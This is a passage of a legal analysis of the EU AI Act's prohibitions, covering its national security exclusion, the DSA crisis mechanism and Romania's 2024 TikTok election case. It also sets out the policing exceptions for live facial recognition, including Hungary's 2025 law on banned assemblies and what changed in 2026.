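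A good cause doesn't protect the ministry if the system makes a harmful mistake. Suppose the system wrongly flags a devout Muslim boy as a potential extremist and keeps showing him videos about the dangers of his own community. He stops going to school and becomes severely depressed. He is a child and belongs to a religious minority, so an authority could consider the exploitation ban. It would have to show that the system exploited his vulnerability, not just that it misclassified him. This would be considerably easier to show if the ministry had learned of such cases and changed nothing.

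### An intelligence service's influence campaign

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. For example, it wouldn't cover a Member State's intelligence service using AI to write thousands of fake messages urging an enemy's soldiers to desert, even if some of the soldiers might die as a result. The same is true if a contractor runs the campaign. If the service uses an ordinary commercial chatbot, the chatbot's provider is still subject to the Act, but this use is not.

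The Act should apply, however, if the same service runs a campaign against the opposition at home to keep the government in office. Winning an election is not national security under the court's definition, even if the government calls it that. An authority would still have to prove that the campaign was likely to cause significant harm to individuals.

In practice, the authority might never find out about the system, because the service would classify it. The government would also insist that the exclusion applied. The British rules on bulk data reached the CJEU only after a campaign group had brought a case before a special tribunal. By then, according to the judgment, one of the agencies had been acquiring data under those rules since 2001.

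If the service instead ordered a large platform to rank the service's messages higher in people's feeds, the Act would probably still apply to the platform, because its ranking software would still serve its ordinary commercial purposes.

### A commercial feed that a foreign state exploits

A foreign state can also influence voters without building its own recommender system. It can run thousands of fake accounts that like and comment on a candidate's videos, so that a platform's engagement ranking predicts that real users will like the videos too.

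The platform can't rely on the national security exclusion, since it runs the feed for profit. The foreign state couldn't easily rely on it either, because recital 24 bases the exclusion on the powers of the Member States, even though the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity". The manipulation ban could therefore cover the fake accounts if they run on AI, since the Act applies to foreign operators whose output reaches people in the EU. But an order or a fine would hardly deter a hostile intelligence service, so regulators have more to gain from focusing on the platform.

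Under the DSA, public security gives the Commission a reason to demand more from platforms. Lawmakers added Article 36, the crisis mechanism, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On the recommendation of the board of national DSA regulators, the Commission can then require a very large online platform to:

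1. assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat;
2. take effective and proportionate measures against this, such as changing its recommender system;
3. report back to the Commission.

The platform chooses the measures. The requirements can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows when such a power might be useful. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely featured in the polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote, after his videos spread widely on TikTok. Romania's president then declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign involving about 25,000 TikTok accounts, most of which had become very active two weeks before the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.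 Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

The AI Act's bans did not yet apply. The Commission didn't use the DSA's crisis mechanism, and it seems never to have done so. It ordered TikTok to preserve data and, on 17 December, opened a case under the DSA's ordinary rules on systemic risk, partly about whether outsiders could manipulate TikTok's recommender system. None of the Commission's three sets of findings against TikTok in 2026 concerned that case. The crisis mechanism might have led to changes in TikTok's feed within weeks, but the Commission would first have had to decide that a threat in one country affected a "significant" part of the EU.

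The case also shows why a regulator should be careful about claims of foreign interference. The declassified documents pointed towards a state actor and described Russian operations against Romania, but they contained little proof of who had organised the TikTok campaign. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The DSA has an advantage here because it requires platforms to deal with the risk of coordinated fake accounts regardless of who pays for them.

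### Is the exclusion a blank cheque?

Campaigners objected to the exclusion before lawmakers adopted it. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) warned of a "huge regulatory gap" if the EU and the Council of Europe, which was negotiating its own AI treaty, both left out national security. Both went on to exclude it. Verfassungsblog says critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover other fields, such as border control, partly because the Member States have no common definition of it. It adds that governments set a bad precedent when they invoked national security to avoid EU scrutiny over the phone spyware Pegasus.

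Statewatch's *Cop out*, which criticises the Act's security exemptions, lists possible uses of AI that include monitoring how well individual migrants integrate and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch knew of nobody yet using AI for these purposes. Neither would count as national security under the CJEU's definition, but if a government insisted on the label, it could take a long time for a court to reject it.

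The main defence of the exemption is that the EU had little choice. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each Member State, and an ordinary EU law can't override a treaty. This is a good reason for exempting intelligence agencies but a weaker one for exempting their suppliers, since *Privacy International* shows that EU law can regulate private companies even when they act on a government's orders for national security. Lawmakers could have required those suppliers to obey Article 5 and decided not to.

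The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, since it has no general exclusion for national security, and EU data protection law can apply if an agency's data come from private companies. According to Verfassungsblog, few companies are likely to find it profitable to build systems purely for national security, since a single sale to the police brings a product under the Act. That is more reassuring for general surveillance software, which has many potential buyers, than for covert influence tools, whose makers may want only intelligence services as customers.

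## How are the policing exceptions used?

Article 5's exceptions for public security apply to its ban on real-time remote biometric identification, not to its bans on manipulative and exploitative AI. Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use this technology in publicly accessible spaces, but lists three purposes for which a country may allow it. The technology identifies people at a distance as they pass, by comparing features such as their face, gait or voice with a database. Live facial recognition is the main example.

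Unlike the manipulation and exploitation bans, the ban on live facial recognition by police doesn't require harm. It applies as soon as the police start comparing faces, unless they have a permitted purpose and have followed a set procedure. A police force can ask a judge for permission to scan faces at a railway station, but a judge can't permit it to use a system that breaks the manipulation ban.

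### What the ban leaves out

The ban covers only the use of live facial recognition, so companies may sell it and cities may install it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a city puts facial recognition cameras near places of worship, doctors' offices and places popular with LGBT people. The city may install them but may not use them to identify passers-by indiscriminately. The equipment can therefore be in place long before a judge considers any request to use it.

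The ban also covers only law enforcement, whether by the police or by someone acting on their behalf. A shopping centre that scans faces to find shoplifters for its own purposes doesn't break the ban, but it does if the police have entrusted it with the search. Other laws may still prohibit the centre's own scanning. The Guidelines mention a Dutch supermarket that data protection law barred from using live facial recognition against shoplifters.

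Online spaces are outside the ban because they aren't physical places. Neither the ban nor its exceptions therefore apply to feeds.

The most important limit on the ban is that it covers only "real-time" use. Identification after a significant delay doesn't count as real-time, and the European Commission says that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. If the police scan everybody who enters a concert, they are using the technology in real time. If they film the audience and run the software after an incident, the use is retrospective. Article 5 doesn't forbid retrospective use, but the Act treats such systems as high-risk.

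### The three permitted purposes

The police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. They may also try to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to somebody's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They need concrete information, such as a tip that a former student is about to attack his university, rather than a general worry about crime.

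The remaining purpose is to locate or identify people suspected of certain serious crimes. The crime must appear in Annex II of the Act, which has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The same conditions apply to finding someone who has already been convicted.

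The European Commission's examples show how narrow these purposes are. The table assumes that the police have met all the other conditions.

| What the police want to do | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find a man who is looking for people to stab in a park | Yes | Imminent threat to life |
| Find a wanted drug trafficker whom they expect at a festival, using his photograph | Probably | Listed crime and a specific target |
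| Check everyone at the festival against a list of wanted people | No | No specific target |
| Find a burglar whom witnesses have described | No | Burglary is not on the list |

### Searching for an abducted child

Suppose a man has kidnapped a girl called Lea, and witnesses saw him drive off along a motorway. The police want to use live facial recognition at the service stations on his route. Searching for her is a permitted purpose, but the police must also meet several conditions.

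Police need a national law to use live facial recognition, because the AI Act doesn't itself authorise its use. Each Member State decides whether to allow it, and for which of the Act's three permitted purposes. The national law can be stricter than the Act but not more permissive. The government must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting the law, and the Commission warns that an unnotified law may be unenforceable in court.

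Before using the system for the first time, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes the system, its accuracy and how it could affect everyone concerned, including people who walk past the cameras. Because the assessment is general, the police should already have it when Lea disappears. The Commission expected them to carry it out even before the Act's rules on high-risk systems applied. Lawmakers have since postponed those rules, but Article 5 itself requires the assessment, so the police presumably still need one.

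They must also register the system in an EU database, in a section that the public can't see.

A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each individual use. According to the Commission, a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not be independent enough. The police have to show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limit it to specific times, places and people. In Lea's case, the search might cover the service stations on one motorway for the next 12 hours, with only her photographs in the database. If number-plate cameras could find the car just as quickly, the judge should probably refuse.

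If waiting for the judge would make the search useless, the police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. They can also register the system afterwards. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the images and results, along with any database they built for the search. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee may keep the data until the final decision.

The police also may not arrest a man who seems to be with Lea, or take any other decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, based on the system's output alone. Normally, at least two trained people must separately confirm a match.

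After each use, the police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. These authorities send the Commission annual reports, which include the number of authorisation requests and how they were decided. The Commission must then publish its own annual report with the combined figures.

The four-year threshold doesn't apply to the search for Lea, because she is a victim, but it would apply if the police also wanted to use the cameras to find the kidnapper. Kidnapping is on the list, so they would only have to check that the maximum sentence for it in their country is at least four years.

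### Identifying people at a banned march

If the police ban a peaceful march and thousands of people attend anyway, committing a petty offence punishable by a fine, the police may not use live facial recognition to identify them. The marchers aren't missing or in need of rescue, and they don't threaten anybody's life. Their offence is not on the list and carries no prison sentence. A judge couldn't authorise the search. Parliament couldn't make it lawful by raising the penalty to five years in prison either, because attending a banned march would still not be on the list.

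If the police learned that a particular man planned to attack the marchers, they could ask to use the cameras to find him, but they could not use the same operation to collect the marchers' names.

However, the police might identify protesters later. The Guidelines describe a protester who organised a march without notifying the authorities, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. The police compare footage from street cameras with photographs on social media. Article 5 doesn't forbid this because the search is retrospective, even though the offence is well below the four-year threshold.

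The European Commission doubts that such a search would be lawful under other rules. It based the example on *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition against a protester was disproportionate, whether live or retrospective. There had been no risk to public order or transport safety. The protester in the Commission's example would therefore have a good case under human rights and data protection law, but not under Article 5.

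This is a serious weakness in the ban, which is partly meant to stop surveillance from discouraging protest. Someone deciding whether to join a march can't tell whether the police will check the footage that afternoon or the following week, and may stay at home in either case.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary is the main test of these limits. In March 2025, its parliament allowed bans on assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality. It also let the police use facial recognition in all proceedings for petty offences. EDRi says parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They took effect on 15 April, about ten weeks after Article 5 began to apply.

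This made Hungary the first EU country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). Eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, reported that people who attended one risked a fine of up to €500. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, said in a November 2025 submission that the authorities could collect these fines like taxes, without giving people an effective way to challenge them.

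Viktor Orbán's government defended the ban on such assemblies as child protection. In a note that March, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) explained that a constitutional amendment supported this defence by placing children's rights above every other fundamental right except the right to life. But the defence doesn't answer the objection under the AI Act, because Article 5 has no general exception for protecting children. It allows live facial recognition to protect them only where one of the three purposes applies, as in the search for Lea. The Hungarian power also went far beyond marches that children might see, because it covered any petty offence.

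In the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, four civil liberties organisations argued that the new rules broke the Act. They are clearly right if the police identify marchers in real time, since attending a banned march isn't a crime listed in Annex II and a Hungarian law can't authorise what Article 5 forbids. If the police only search recorded footage after people have gone home, the argument under Article 5 fails, although *Glukhin* would still be a strong argument against the practice. The Article 5 argument therefore depends on how quickly the police compare the images, and it is not clear that they ever used facial recognition at a march.

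The government could also have argued, though probably without success, that identifying people who commit petty offences isn't "law enforcement" because those offences aren't crimes. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and the Commission's Guidelines give police measures at demonstrations as an example. It would also be perverse if the police could scan faces for offences too minor to count as crimes but not for burglary.

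The European Commission criticised the law but was slow to act. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in March 2025 that it would not hesitate to take measures to uphold EU law (heise online, *Pride parades*). Seven months later, campaigners were still asking the EU to protect people from AI surveillance at a Pride march in Pécs (EDRi, *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, 2025). The Commission does not seem to have brought a case over the facial recognition rules.

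### What changed in 2026

Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government on 12 April 2026. Nine days later, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind the assembly ban was contrary to EU law. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) notes that this was the first time the court had found a country in breach of the EU's founding values. The case began before the AI Act existed and did not concern facial recognition. But the ruling undermined the ban on marches, and without a valid ban, attending a march is not an offence for the police to investigate.

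In June, prosecutors dropped the charges they had brought in February against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs marches. The police also accepted that year's Budapest Pride. But the rules were still in force on 18 June, when six organisations asked the new government to repeal them, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026). The organisations wanted the government to restore the facial recognition law's earlier wording, then hold a public consultation on which offences were serious enough to justify using the technology. They said the 2025 change was obviously meant to scare people away from Pride.

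Hungary's parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection law in October. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed this but wanted a review of other discriminatory provisions. It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the police's power to use facial recognition for petty offences. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* says the organisation will support possible lawsuits if the legislation stays in place. Such lawsuits would be worthwhile even under a friendlier government, because a later one could use the same power against other protesters.

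### Laws and reports elsewhere

It is also unclear how many other Member States have passed laws allowing live facial recognition, or whether the Commission has published its first annual report. The Commission has promised to put the national laws on a public website, where people could compare each law with the three permitted purposes. This matters because the Commission says a law is not presumed to comply with the Act just because the Commission has been notified of it.

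The annual reports will reveal less about individual operations because they must leave out sensitive operational data, which could include where the police used the cameras. A figure such as "40 requests, 39 approved" might mean that the police ask only when they have a strong case, or that judges approve almost anything. The reports also depend on the police notifying each use. If a force treats a quick search of fresh footage as retrospective, the search won't appear in the figures.
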